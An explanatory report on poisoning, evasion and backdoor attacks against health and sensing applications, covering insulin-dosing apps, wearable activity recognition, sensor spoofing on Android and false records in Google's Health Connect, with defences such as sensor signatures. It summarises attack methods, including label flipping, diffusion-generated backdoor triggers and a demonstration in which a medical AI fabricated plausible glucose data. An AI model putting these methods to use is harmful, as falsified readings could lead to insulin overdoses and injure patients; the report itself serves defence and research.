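# Poisoning attacks on health and sensing applications: how manipulated sensor data from phones and wearables could produce harmful medical advice

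## How health apps and devices learn from sensor data

A poisoning attack corrupts the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that its later outputs are wrong. In health and sensing applications, the data come from phones, watches, glucose monitors and implants, and the outputs range from exercise tips to insulin doses. A model that has learned from false readings may keep giving bad advice after the readings are accurate again. Whether it does depends on how and when the model learns, which varies greatly between products.

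Some apps help people with diabetes decide how much insulin to take. Such an app uses recent glucose readings, past insulin doses, meal times and carbohydrates to predict the user's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead, then suggests a dose. Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) set up a system of this kind in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*. They based it on Dreamed Advisor Pro, an app approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but used a well-known public learning technique because the app's maker does not disclose its own.

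The researchers then altered readings on their way from the glucose meter to the app. In their scenario, the attack works even though the insulin pump and the cloud server are both secure. The altered readings look like ordinary glucose values, but they lead the model to make a wrong prediction. Too large an insulin dose can send blood glucose dangerously low, and too small a dose leaves it high. Elnawawy and colleagues add that such an error would be much harder for a person to spot at home, with no clinician watching.

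This experiment did not change the model, so once the altered readings stopped, the next suggestion would be based on true data again. If a model learns from its user's readings, altered readings may keep affecting its suggestions even after the readings return to normal.

### From sensor to advice

Each of these systems starts with a sensor that measures something about the body. A continuous glucose monitor sits under the skin and reports a reading every few minutes, while a watch measures blood flow with light and movement with an accelerometer. The sensor sends its readings by radio to a phone or another relay. *Personalized Model-Based Design of Human Centric AI enabled CPS* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) describes systems in which the phone may run the control algorithm or only forward the data to a cloud server, and some products that put the controller and the pump in one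 device.

Many readings also pass through a shared health-data store, such as Apple's Health app or Health Connect on Android, where several apps can read and write data with the user's permission. A model may therefore use a reading that came from one company's sensor and was recorded by another company's app. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, regard this mixing of products as the main difference between medical devices and cars or industrial plant. A single manufacturer usually designs and integrates a car's electronics, but patients or clinicians often put together the parts of a medical system after buying them. Dreamed Advisor Pro, for example, accepts nine models of continuous glucose monitor and every approved fingerstick meter, so its developers can't know in advance which combination a given user will have.

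The model's output then goes to a person or a machine. The FDA-cleared app d-Nav recommends insulin doses based on a patient's glucose history and data such as meals and sleep, and the patient or a caregiver sets the pump accordingly. Of the five cleared devices that Hallajiyan and colleagues examined, only d-Nav works without a medical practitioner's direct involvement. Automated insulin delivery connects a glucose monitor, a dosing algorithm and a pump in a loop, so nobody has to approve each adjustment. AI health assistants that comment on wearable data only give advice.

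Systems for human activity recognition, which use motion sensors to infer whether someone is walking, sitting or falling, have much the same layout. Liagkou, Sakka and Stylios (2022), in *Security and Privacy Vulnerabilities in Human Activity Recognition systems*, describe a working system in which a wearable sends data through a phone to a cloud platform, and a machine-learning service returns the patient's activity and notifies the patient and caregiver. If the service mistakes a fall for sitting down, the caregiver gets no warning. The platform sends the readings to the service both to train the model and to identify the patient's activity, so one false data stream could affect both.

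### Shared models, personal models and updates

*Big Data, Machine Learning, and Personalization in Health Systems* (Canali, Falcetta and colleagues, 2025) uses a glucose monitor that flags anomalies to explain the difference between shared and personal models. For a shared model, the developer runs a learning procedure L on a large database D of many people's records to produce a model A = L(D). The model then takes the user's new reading x and outputs y = A(x). For a personal model, the user first records their own data Δ, perhaps a week of glucose readings with the anomalies marked, and the same procedure produces A = L(Δ). A user's false reading can enter a shared model only as x, but it can also enter a personal model through Δ and so change the function applied to every later x.

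Canali and colleagues found that shared models were still far more common in 2025. One example is the Apple Watch feature that warns of possible high blood pressure. Apple (2025) developed it with data from more than 100,000 study participants. A first stage learned general features of the optical pulse signal from unlabelled recordings. A second learned to score hypertension risk by comparing those features with readings from home blood-pressure cuffs. The labelled training set covered only 3,216 people. The watch takes a 60-second sample roughly every two hours, averages the scores over 30 days and compares the result with a threshold. Apple locked the algorithm after development, so it does not learn from wearers' data. To poison that version, an attacker would have had to corrupt Apple's study data before release. A wearer who fed false pulse signals to a finished watch could change only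 their own notifications.

Other shared models depend on their users for training data. Liagkou and colleagues describe activity recognition in which users take part in training with their private data and the provider distributes the resulting model. The research model SensorFM is also a shared model. Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting the raw data. Each phone computes an update to the model from its own readings, and a central server combines the updates. This protects privacy but leaves the server with no readings to inspect.

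A device can adapt to its wearer simply by keeping a baseline, a record of what is usual for that person. Shanklin (2026), in *How Your Smartwatch And AI Might Detect Early Signs Of Illness*, writes that wearables are best at noticing breaks from the body's usual patterns. They need a baseline to do this. Insulin systems rely more heavily on personal adaptation. Trio, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery, estimates from the user's own recent data how strongly insulin acts on them, and the commercial Omnipod 5 also adapts to its wearer. Trio's estimate matters because a shift in its sensitivity ratio from 1.0 to 0.5 effectively doubles insulin dosing, according to *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (Screven, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

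Canali and colleagues warn that a personal model can lose accuracy as its user ages or lives differently, a problem that machine-learning researchers call concept drift. The obvious remedy is to keep adapting the model instead of training it only once, but each update gives false readings another chance to influence it.

Finally, manufacturers can change how a device behaves through updates. A company may retrain a shared model on data gathered since the last release, so any false readings in that data can affect every user at once. It may also rewrite the code around the learned part. Screven and colleagues studied a rewrite in which Trio's developers moved the dosing algorithm to a new programming language and fixed bugs. Between March and December 2025, the old and new versions ran side by side on the same inputs for eight users, but the new version did not control actual dosing. Across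 736,480 runs, the sensitivity estimates disagreed 1.22% of the time and the final dosing decisions 0.07%. One bug, which dropped some pump events from the record of insulin still active in the body, explained 73% of the disagreements over sensitivity, showing that a record-keeping error can alter what the system estimates about its user even without an attacker.

In simulation, 30 virtual patients spent 84.9% of their time in the target glucose range under either version. The paper still advises caution because Trio's users tune their own settings over weeks and months in response to how the algorithm behaves. If the algorithm has been underestimating the effect of insulin, they will have compensated, and a correct fix can then cause an overdose. In a system like this, both the user and the software adapt based on sensor data.

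### The same false reading as evasion and as poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen. In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or modifies training data or, in federated learning, sends a corrupted update while the model is being trained. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters an input so that the model gets that one case wrong. In image recognition, the alteration often has to go unnoticed by people. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that altered glucose data has to be physiologically plausible, or the app may reject it.

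An adaptive health device keeps learning while it is in use, so the same sensor reading can both guide its advice and train its model. In a simplified example with invented figures, a dosing rule aims for a glucose of 110 mg/dL and assumes that one unit of insulin lowers this user's glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 210, it gives (210 − 110) / 50 = 2 units. Some hours later, the user's true glucose is 110, as intended, but the app receives a reading of 160.

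If the model is fixed, it now gives (160 − 110) / 50 = 1 further unit, which the user does not need. That unit pushes their true glucose towards 60, which is hypoglycaemia by any usual threshold. This kind of attack, called evasion, may put someone in hospital, but it leaves the model's correct figure of 50 unchanged, so the next true reading gets the right dose.

An adaptive model gives the same needless unit and then also learns from the false reading. Two units seem to have lowered glucose by only 50, which implies 25 per unit. Suppose the model moves its old estimate of 50 per unit a fifth of the way towards this new value, giving 50 + 0.2 × (25 − 50) = 45. The next day every reading is true, yet a glucose of 210 now leads to a dose of 100 / 45, or about 2.2 units, where 2 would be right. After five false readings that each imply 25 per unit, the estimate falls to about 33 and the dose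 rises to 3 units. The false readings have poisoned the model by corrupting the estimate it uses for later doses. True readings will correct the estimate, but each closes only a fifth of the gap, so halving the error takes about three of them. The user gets too much insulin in the meantime.

How long the damage from a false reading lasts depends on how far back the model's data goes. Trio uses at most the last 24 hours of data, according to Screven and colleagues, so a false reading drops out of its calculations within a day. But if the user changed a setting by hand because of that reading, the change can remain in place indefinitely.

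False data injection means replacing true sensor readings with invented ones. It is poisoning if the model learns from those readings and evasion if the model is fixed. The idea comes from control engineering. *DSTAN-Med* (2026) credits the formal theory to Mo and Sinopoli, who showed that an attacker with partial knowledge of a computer-controlled physical system could invent measurements that push its actuators off course without triggering its error monitor. Later researchers applied the idea to power grids, water networks and medical sensors.

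In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a hidden rule during training, and the model then works normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. According to NIST, this is the only attack in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later input.

The distinction between poisoning and evasion matters because much of the published work on attacking health AI concerns evasion and reveals little about learning. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found in a survey of the field that 43.8% of studies dealt with evasion and 41.1% with diagnosis from images. They found only a handful of attacks in patient monitoring, where most wearables belong. One of these, by Shahid and colleagues, is true poisoning. It flipped labels in the training data of wearable activity monitors, so the model learned from movements labeled as the wrong activity. *Adaptive and Robust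 Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (2025) notes that the same group later extended the method to federated learning. The original attack assumed access to the training data, which is a strong assumption. The glucose-app experiment, by contrast, is evasion. Bird, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies*, also demonstrated evasion, using a real glucose sensor and a simulated patient, because they measured extra insulin in response to the false readings themselves.

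Elnawawy and colleagues looked at 20 FDA-approved devices and searched the literature for known attacks on the type of algorithm each one used. This method shows where a device might be weak but doesn't prove that any product is. Most of the algorithms were vulnerable to evasion and only a few to poisoning, which they explain by noting that evasion needs fewer false inputs. The devices exposed to poisoning were mostly in hospitals and diagnostic centres, where one set of sensors gathers data from many patients. The explanation about false inputs fits models trained on large datasets, but a personal model may learn from a week of one person's readings, so a few false ones make up a much larger share of its data.

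### Who would falsify a reading

A criminal who wants money has the most to gain from attacking a shared model, because damaging a product with many users gives leverage over the company or hospital that depends on it. Chang and colleagues list poisoning training data, along with ransomware and theft of records, among the things cybercriminals could do once inside a hospital's systems. A criminal who wants to injure one person, the scenario in the glucose-app study, would tamper with that person's own readings and would not need to attack the shared model.

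An abusive partner would also gain from manipulating a victim's sensor data, either by controlling the victim or by causing harm that looks like a flare-up of a chronic illness. Someone who lives with the victim may know the phone's passcode and can handle the sensor, so they may need little technical skill. Chang and colleagues' survey of research papers describes attacks by patients, clinicians, suppliers of machine-learning services, organisations such as insurers, and cybercriminals. It does not include partners, but a survey of research papers is a poor guide to how often this happens at home.

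A customer whose insurance premium depends on step counts may fake steps to get a discount. Chang and colleagues say patients may also falsify their own data to hide a stigmatised condition or move up a surgery waiting list. Ngabonziza and colleagues expect the temptation to be strongest where treatment depends on behaviour, as in type 2 diabetes, addiction and obesity, and they observe that designers usually assume the wearer will not cheat. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, because the cheater is the device's rightful user. The insurance customer means no harm, but if the insurer trains a shared model on the fake steps, other people will get advice from a model that has learned the wrong relation between exercise and health.

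Chang and colleagues think that insurers may have the largest financial incentive to manipulate health AI, although they seldom have direct access to the models and would probably need an accomplice. A clinician could profit from outputs that justify unnecessary treatment. As evidence that medical professionals commit fraud on a large scale, the survey cites a US case with 193 defendants, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses. That case concerned healthcare fraud in general, so extending it to tampering with sensor data is conjecture.

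A careless manufacturer doesn't want false readings and gains only the time and money it saves on testing. NIST leaves such faults out of its taxonomy because they involve no adversary. The distinction hardly matters to patients, since accidental faults can also cause serious harm. In November 2025, Abbott Diabetes Care told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors because they were reporting values lower than the true ones. FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* lists 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault that Abbott had reported by January 7, 2026. It describes the danger that people who trust a low reading will skip or delay insulin, or eat carbohydrate they don't need. An adaptive dosing model that used data from such a sensor would also have learned from the low readings, whatever their cause.

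## How false readings get into phones, wearables and implants

Abbott's faulty glucose sensors produced wrong values at the point of measurement. A correct reading can also become false later, on the radio link to the phone, inside the phone's operating system, or in a data store that several apps share. Sometimes the user falsifies it. An attacker has to get close to a sensor to disturb it, but needs an app on the victim's phone to tamper with a shared data store.

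### At the sensor and over the air

A phone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, contains a tiny vibrating mass. Sound at the right pitch makes that mass resonate, and the sensor reports rotation that isn't happening. In *Engineering Sensor Spoofing Protection into the Android Operating System*, Hershkovitz and Oren cite earlier experiments in which researchers used sound to incapacitate drones and to disturb motion sensors in scooters, robots and healthcare devices. An attacker who knows the sensor in detail can choose the false values it reports. This interference affects one nearby device at a time, so it is a poor way to corrupt a model trained on data from thousands of people.

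Hershkovitz and Oren built a defence called SDIOS (Sensor Defense in the Operating System), which sits between the sensor and the apps and judges whether each stretch of gyroscope data looks normal. It first rescales the readings to values x between −1 and 1. It then turns them into a square image in which the cell for moments i and j holds

xᵢxⱼ − √(1 − xᵢ²) · √(1 − xⱼ²)

so that the image relates every moment in the recording to every other. A neural network known as an autoencoder compresses this image and tries to rebuild it. Hershkovitz and Oren trained the network on undisturbed data from 82 people, who left their phones on a table, walked, climbed stairs, typed and played a tilting game. The network therefore rebuilds ordinary movement well and unfamiliar patterns badly. If the rebuilt image differs from the original by more than a set threshold, SDIOS treats the reading as corrupted.

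SDIOS can pass this verdict to apps that can use it, or withhold suspect readings from apps that can't. Withholding them is safer for a model that learns from its data. But a fall detector can't recognise a fall if its readings are withheld, so an attacker who can produce only noise might still disable it.

Hershkovitz and Oren report that SDIOS detected the interference in real time and worked with existing apps, but it needed more computing power than older phones have. They recorded the attack on phones lying still, an easier case than a phone in the pocket of someone walking. They built the prototype only for the gyroscope and assumed that the attacker can't dictate its readings. They suggest comparing the gyroscope with the phone's other motion sensors to guard against an attacker who can.

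An attacker can also target the link that carries readings from a watch, glucose meter or implant to the phone, as Elnawawy and colleagues did in their glucose-app experiment. *Multi-Layered Security Assessment in mHealth Environments* (2025) describes an audit of PHGL-COVID, a remote-monitoring platform that connects a Samsung Galaxy Watch 7 to a phone and a server. The watch sent data to the phone over Bluetooth about every 45 seconds, and the auditors found that it also sent heart rate, step counts and energy figures to outside Bluetooth devices without requiring authorisation. They warn that someone nearby could eavesdrop or replay old data, but they did not get a false reading into the platform. Their phone ran firmware meant for another region, with pre-installed apps hidden from the user, so their findings about the phone may not apply to a standard model.

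The audit also covered the server, where a scan of six software components found 613 known vulnerabilities, 28 of them critical. A flaw there could expose many patients' records at once, including any that the provider uses to train a shared model. The HIPAA Journal's *Vulnerabilities Identified in Dario Health’s Blood Glucose Monitoring Android App* reports similar problems in a commercial product. It describes seven flaws in the app and its servers, and says a remote attacker could have manipulated data, among other things.

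### Inside the phone

Android lets apps read the phone's motion sensors but does not let them change what the sensors report. *SMASheD* (Mohamed, Shrestha and Saxena, 2016) described a way around this restriction. A program started through Android's debugging channel for developers gets more privileges than an ordinary app. Some screenshot and backup apps of the time asked users to connect their phone to a computer and start a helper program this way. If such a helper could also alter sensor data, an ordinary-looking app with only internet access could use it to do so, and the user would get no warning.

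Mohamed and colleagues tested this on three phones, a smartwatch and Google Glass. They implemented seven attacks. Six concerned the touchscreen, and the seventh replayed a recorded hand gesture to fool a defence against malware. They also argued, without building the attack, that malware could cause false alarms in fall detectors for older people by replaying readings that had set off the alarm before. Real movement would interfere with the injected readings, so they expected manipulation to work best while a phone's true readings were steady.

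Mohamed and colleagues recommended that Android tell users what a helper program can access before giving it that access. Nearly ten years later, the debugging channel still offered a way to falsify data. *WhiteLie* (Yadav, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) uses this channel to feed invented data to whichever apps the phone's owner chooses, without modifying the operating system. The test phone ran Android 12, released in 2021, so at least part of the weakness outlasted SMASheD by several years. But WhiteLie changes the data an app receives, not the sensor's own output, and the owner has to set it up. It therefore does not prove that SMASheD's original method still works, or that malware could do the same thing in secret.

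Yadav and colleagues designed WhiteLie to protect privacy. Many apps crash or switch off features when a user refuses them access to location, contacts or the microphone, so WhiteLie lets the user grant access and then send the app false data. The researchers tested it on 70 popular apps, which together requested 678 permissions. It falsified the data behind 78.32% of them, and the apps never used the rest during the tests. No app crashed, and Google's Play Integrity service, which apps can use to check that they are running unmodified on a genuine device, flagged nothing.

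They also tested WhiteLie against an app that guesses where a user is touching the screen from the phone's movements. When WhiteLie replaced the motion data with constant values, the app's accuracy fell from 81.22% to 5.36%. That protects the user from a spying app, but a model that detects walking or falling would presumably also do badly with the same false data. In a separate test on 30 apps that Google had banned, WhiteLie supplied false camera data to two heart-rate apps, among others.

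A customer who wants an insurance discount hardly needs such a sophisticated tool, because they can type in a workout that never happened or lend their tracker to a more active friend. Yadav and colleagues did not test insurance apps, but their result suggests that an insurer who relied on Play Integrity to catch fake steps could miss them.

Falsified data can also reach apps the user didn't expect. Google's *Health Connect policy requirement FAQs* list the approved uses of the company's shared health-data store, which include both apps that pay people for healthy habits and apps that help them manage diabetes. If a user gives both kinds of app access, steps faked for a reward can end up in a medical app.

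### False data in Google's Health Connect

Health Connect, the shared store for health data on Android phones, became part of the operating system with Android 14. According to Google's *Learn about Health Connect*, it can hold data on blood glucose, blood pressure, sleep and menstrual cycles, and it keeps that data on the phone, not on a Google server. An attacker therefore needs access to the phone to add false records, most likely through an app.

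In December 2023 A-SIT, an Austrian centre for secure information technology, examined Health Connect's protections. Its *Analyse der Android Health Connect Schnittstelle* reports that an app needs the user's permission to read each type of data and separate permission to write it, and that the user can withdraw either at any time. A newly installed app can see only the previous 30 days of data. Google reviews an app's request for access before the app can appear in the Play Store, but publishes little about how. Users can also check which apps have accessed their data in the past 24 hours. A-SIT concentrated on reading because it expected a malicious app to steal records, not to add new ones.

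In 2024, the security consultants Sina Yazdanmehr and Lucian Ciobotaru demonstrated an attack that relied on adding false readings. *DeepSec 2024 Talk* (Sanna, 2024) contains their summary and an interview, published before they presented the work at the DeepSec security conference. They had studied healthcare security before, and they suspected a weakness when they learned that Google's Health Connect let apps share data. Because Google had protected it well against conventional attacks, they looked for a way to manipulate the data itself.

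Yazdanmehr and Ciobotaru wrote a malicious app that gathered a user's records from Health Connect and sent them to a medical AI, which invented new data to match the user's medical conditions. With this data, they could make the user's other apps recommend the wrong treatment without the user noticing. They applied the method to apps for diet control, family planning and diabetes, and warned that it could cause serious medical problems. For a diabetes app, the false data included incorrect blood-sugar readings, according to GovInfoSecurity's *How Hackers Can Manipulate AI to Affect Health App Accuracy*.

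The AI supplied the medical knowledge. False glucose values have to look plausible, and one that fits the person's illness and earlier records is much harder to spot than a random one. Yazdanmehr and Ciobotaru argue that attackers no longer need medical expertise, but their own demonstration is imperfect evidence for this because Ciobotaru has a medical degree.

The written accounts do not name the apps or the AI, give a success rate, or explain how the malicious app got its permissions. Health Connect asks the user to approve both reading and writing data, so the app probably had to pass as a useful health app. That may not be very difficult. Yadav and colleagues cite research in which only 17% of Android users paid attention to permissions when installing an app.

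Permissions can also fail for technical reasons. CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-23706* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Croatia's national computer emergency team, describes an Android flaw that could let an attacker bypass health-data permissions without any action by the user. The flaw has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. Yazdanmehr and Ciobotaru do not mention using this flaw.

It is also unclear whether any of the apps in the demonstration learned from the false data. If they only read it and gave bad advice, the attack was evasion. But a shared store could easily turn it into poisoning, because an invented record can stay there long after the malicious app is gone. An app that the user installs later can read the past 30 days of data by default, and more if the user allows it. If a family-planning app predicts fertile days from earlier cycles, and some of those cycles are invented,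 its predictions will be wrong from the start, even though nobody attacked the app itself.

Decisions that depend on the latest reading are less exposed to false records, at least for some users. Dexcom's *Can I share my glucose data with Google Health Connect?* explains that readings from its G6 glucose monitor appear in Health Connect three hours late. An app that gets a G6 user's glucose readings only from Health Connect can't sensibly use them to calculate the next dose. It can still use them to learn how the user's glucose behaves over weeks, and false records would distort what it learns.

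Ciobotaru told GovInfoSecurity that it is "very hard as a doctor to contradict something that the patient sees daily". He and Yazdanmehr advised developers, patients and clinicians to check where data comes from before relying on it. Google tells developers in its policy FAQs that it has not reviewed the data in Health Connect and that they must vet the data's source and quality themselves, particularly for medical uses.

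### Labels and signatures

Since the demonstration, Google has required apps to give more information about their data. In March 2025, *Unlock deeper health insights* (Shaw, 2025) announced that apps using the new version of Google's software kit must label every record with its recording method, such as manual entry or automatic recording by a device, and must give the device type for data from a device. Google presented these changes as a way to improve data quality and did not mention the attack. The same announcement introduced separate permissions for reading data in the background and for reading records more than 30 days old. Those permissions limit what an app can learn about a user, but they don't stop it from adding false records.

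The new labels don't stop it either, because the app that writes a record also chooses its labels. On Android 17, an app can label a record with the registered identifier of a medical device model, to distinguish clinical readings from ordinary wearable data. The system automatically grants permission to do this when the user installs the app. Google's *Metadata requirements* acknowledges that Health Connect "does not validate the authenticity" of the identifier and advises apps to look it up in a regulator's database. The lookup can confirm that the model exists and has clearance, but not that the reading came from a device of that model.

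Apps can also mislabel the source of their data without malicious intent. In a post on Fitbit's community forum, *Data sent to Health Connect badly formatted*, a developer complained that the Fitbit app marked activities as automatically recorded when users had entered them by hand. A model that relied on this label would have treated users' own claims as sensor data.

The name of the app that wrote a record is more reliable because, according to Google's *DataOrigin*, the platform fills it in. A malicious app should therefore not be able to pass off its records as Dexcom's. Google's *Data display and attribution* tells developers to show users the source app's name and icon, which gives attentive users a chance to notice an unfamiliar app. Users can also rank their apps, and if two report different step counts, Health Connect gives priority to the one ranked higher, according to Google's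 *Manage your Health Connect data*. Removing an app from the list keeps its data out of the totals, but the app can still write to the store.

An app that learns from Health Connect could go further and accept data only from sources it knows, but this can also block genuine data. Budhraja (2026), writing for the health-data company Sahha, reports that Health Connect changed the source name on the phone's own step counts in June 2026. Apps that accepted only the old name kept their old records but silently stopped receiving new ones.

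Google (2025) told developers in May 2025 that their apps could now read medical records in the store and add new ones, including allergies, medications and lab results. A false entry could therefore give an app wrong information about a person's treatment as well as their latest measurements.

Signed readings would offer stronger protection than labels. The sensor would use its secret key k to compute a signature s = Sign(k, reading, time, device) and send it with the reading. Any app with the matching public key could check the signature, but only the sensor could produce it. If malware changed a glucose value from 110 to 160, the check would fail. Because the signature also covers the time, an attacker couldn't present yesterday's reading as today's. The metadata that Google requires for Health Connect does not include this signature.

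| Where the reading changes | Existing defence | Would a signature from the sensor reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor, through interference | SDIOS, a research prototype for gyroscopes | No, the sensor would sign the false value |
| On the wireless link or relay | Encryption and pairing | Yes |
| In the phone's operating system | App permissions and integrity checks | Yes, if the sensor signs before the phone's software handles the reading |
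| In a shared data store | Write permissions and the name of the writing app | Yes, but records typed in by hand would have no signature to check |
| Through the user | Recording-method labels | Only if the user edits the data, not if a friend wears the tracker |

A valid signature shows which device produced a reading, but not that the reading is true. Abbott's faulty sensors would have signed their low values just as they signed correct ones. Signatures are also hard to use in practice because apps seldom pass on raw sensor data. A step count summarises thousands of motion readings, and the sensor's signature on those readings does not cover the total. The app that calculated the total would have to add its own signature, and whoever received the count would have to trust that app.

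Attestation is meant to establish that trust. The phone or a service such as Play Integrity certifies that the app and the device's software are genuine and unmodified. Relying on this alone is risky, because WhiteLie altered the data that genuine apps received while they were running, and Play Integrity did not detect it.

### Cases outside research

Nobody has publicly documented a case of malware altering a person's health readings outside research. The known malicious health apps have had other purposes. In *Auditing and Attributing Behaviours of Suspicious Android Health Applications*, Salman, Sentana and colleagues collected 15,893 health apps from Google Play as of January 2021 and examined 381 that looked suspicious. Antivirus tools identified adware in 45% of these and trojans in 25%, and 88% contained code to collect users' information for outside companies. Some of these detections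 may have been false alarms, since at least two of the 68 antivirus tools flagged only 130 of the 381 apps.

Yadav and colleagues tested 30 banned apps, not all of them health apps. The apps uploaded private files, read sensors in the background, tracked users' locations or sent text messages without permission. An app's operator can make money from advertising, stolen data or premium text messages without knowing anything about the victim's health, but would find it harder to profit from falsifying someone's glucose readings.

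This record is less reassuring than it looks because both groups of researchers were looking mainly for apps that took data, and Salman and colleagues collected their sample before Health Connect existed. An altered reading would also be hard to recognise afterwards, because a patient whose glucose app gave bad advice would probably suspect the sensor, a meal or the illness itself long before suspecting another app on their phone.

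## Poisoning a model trained on many people's data

A dishonest contributor to a shared model can affect its other users without supplying most of the training data. The learning algorithm adjusts the model to reduce its average error over all the training examples, and it treats every label as correct. If enough examples near the boundary between two activities are mislabeled, the algorithm moves the boundary.

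*Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, 2015) is an early study of poisoning in medicine. Its method adds false records to the training set, either to make the model favour one diagnosis or to make it unreliable in general. The method worked with six learning algorithms and five healthcare datasets, so the weakness was not limited to one kind of model. Attackers could use it if they knew only summary statistics of the training data. In some cases, attackers with no access to the data could also use it, though with less effect.

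The same study proposed continuously monitoring the model's accuracy for unexpected changes as a defence. This can reveal an attack that makes the model worse for everybody, but an attack that targets a small group of patients, or works only when a certain pattern appears, may hardly change the overall accuracy.

### Flipped labels

In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022) attacked activity recognition by changing only the labels on sensor readings, so that a recording of walking might enter the training set as standing. They had in mind apps that gather training data from volunteers' own phones, where nobody can see what the volunteer is really doing.

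Collecting data in a laboratory is safer but reaches few people. Shahid and colleagues used UCI HAR, a dataset from 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 who wore a smartphone while they walked, climbed and descended stairs, sat, stood and lay down. Its creators filmed the sessions to get the labels right. Shahid and colleagues picked some of the training samples at random, gave each one a random wrong label, and trained four common types of model on the resulting data. One was a multi-layer perceptron, which is a simple neural network, and the other three were based on decision trees. The table gives the percentage of test samples that each model identified correctly.

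| Labels flipped | Multi-layer perceptron | Decision tree | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 86 | 92 | 96 |
| 1% | 93 | 83 | 92 | 93 |
| 5% | 77 | 65 | 84 | 83 |
| 10% | 71 | 63 | 80 | 80 |
| 15% | 39 | 35 | 56 | 55 |
| 30% | 19 | 18 | 27 | 27 |

Flipping 1% of the labels made little difference, but flipping 5% lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 percentage points. With 30% flipped, it did barely better than random guessing among six activities, which would be right 17% of the time. The attack also took very little skill. Shahid and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the model and part of its training data, and their full method tries several random selections of labels to flip and keeps the most damaging. In the experiment, they made only one random selection, which needs none of that knowledge.

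The losses are larger than random flips should cause. If 30% of the walking samples get random wrong labels, 70% are still labeled walking, and each of the five wrong labels appears on only about 6%. A model that follows the majority should still predict walking. Shahid and colleagues do not explain why accuracy collapses between 10% and 15%, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone uses its percentages to decide how much bad data a product can tolerate.

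An attacker who carefully chose which labels to flip might need to flip fewer. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* distinguishes random flips from flips between activities with similar movements, such as sitting and standing, which are harder to notice. The models in the UCI HAR experiment confused those two activities even without an attack, so a developer could mistake the additional errors for an ordinary weakness. Shahid and colleagues also describe an attacker who teaches a model to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting down. They did not test this, and UCI HAR contains no falls.

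### Backdoors in sensor models

A backdoor can leave a model's everyday accuracy almost unchanged. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) reports planting one through synthetic training data. Developers often have few recordings from some groups, such as older adults, and can fill the gap with a diffusion model, which removes random noise step by step until the result resembles a real recording. A written description can steer the process towards a certain age or activity. An attacker with access to part of this process changes the description, for example by pairing a recording of walking with text about an old man running.

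Briston and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training samples in three datasets. They measured ordinary performance with the F1 score, which counts both missed and false detections and equals 1 for a perfect model. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.96 for the movements of car-factory workers, from 0.93 to 0.87 for everyday activities, and from 0.95 to 0.90 for hand gestures. They report that the trigger worked more than 80% of the time. On the factory data, the trigger's success rate rose from 60% to 90% as they increased the number of examples per activity from 5 to 20.

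A tenth of the training data is a lot for one attacker to control, and a careful developer might well notice a six-point fall in the F1 score. The datasets also include very few people: four in the everyday-activity set and two in the gesture set. A more basic problem is that the attacker triggers the backdoor by running a recording through the same generator, which may change the recording enough to make any model misclassify it. Briston and colleagues do not report how often a model with no backdoor would misclassify the altered recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack's success came from poisoning.

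In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) fooled models by making small changes to sensor recordings. They call their attack a backdoor, but they trained the target model on clean data and never changed it, so this report classes it as evasion. They trained a separate network to make the changes, using only the target model's answers as feedback. The changed recordings fooled a system that identifies people by their walk 91% of the time, and two activity-recognition models 97% and 98% of the time. The average change was between 12% and 26% of the original values. Random noise altered the walking data far more but succeeded only 7% of the time.

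Chathoth and Lee then tried two standard defences against backdoors, one that looks for unusual groups in the model's internal activity and one that removes parts of the network. Neither helped, which is unsurprising because the model contained no backdoor. A convincing test of a sensor backdoor would also give the same triggered recordings to a clean model, and attribute only the difference between the two models' results to the poisoning.

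Some attackers may not need the training data. *TrojanTime* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a finished model that classifies time series, the general type of data that sensors produce. The attacker builds substitute training data from an unrelated dataset, then continues training the model on clean and poisoned versions of that substitute data. Further adjustments preserve the model's accuracy on normal inputs. The paper tests the attack on a general collection of time series, not on wearables in particular, but a company that buys a trained model for its health app would face the same kind of risk from its supplier.

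### Are 100 to 500 samples enough?

Briston and colleagues needed to poison a tenth of the data, which would be impractical for a model trained on millions of recordings. But *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 41 security studies, concludes that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare model whatever the size of the dataset, usually with a success rate of at least 60%. In the paper's opening example, an insider inserts 250 images into a training set of a million, or 0.025% of the total, and the model begins to miss early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

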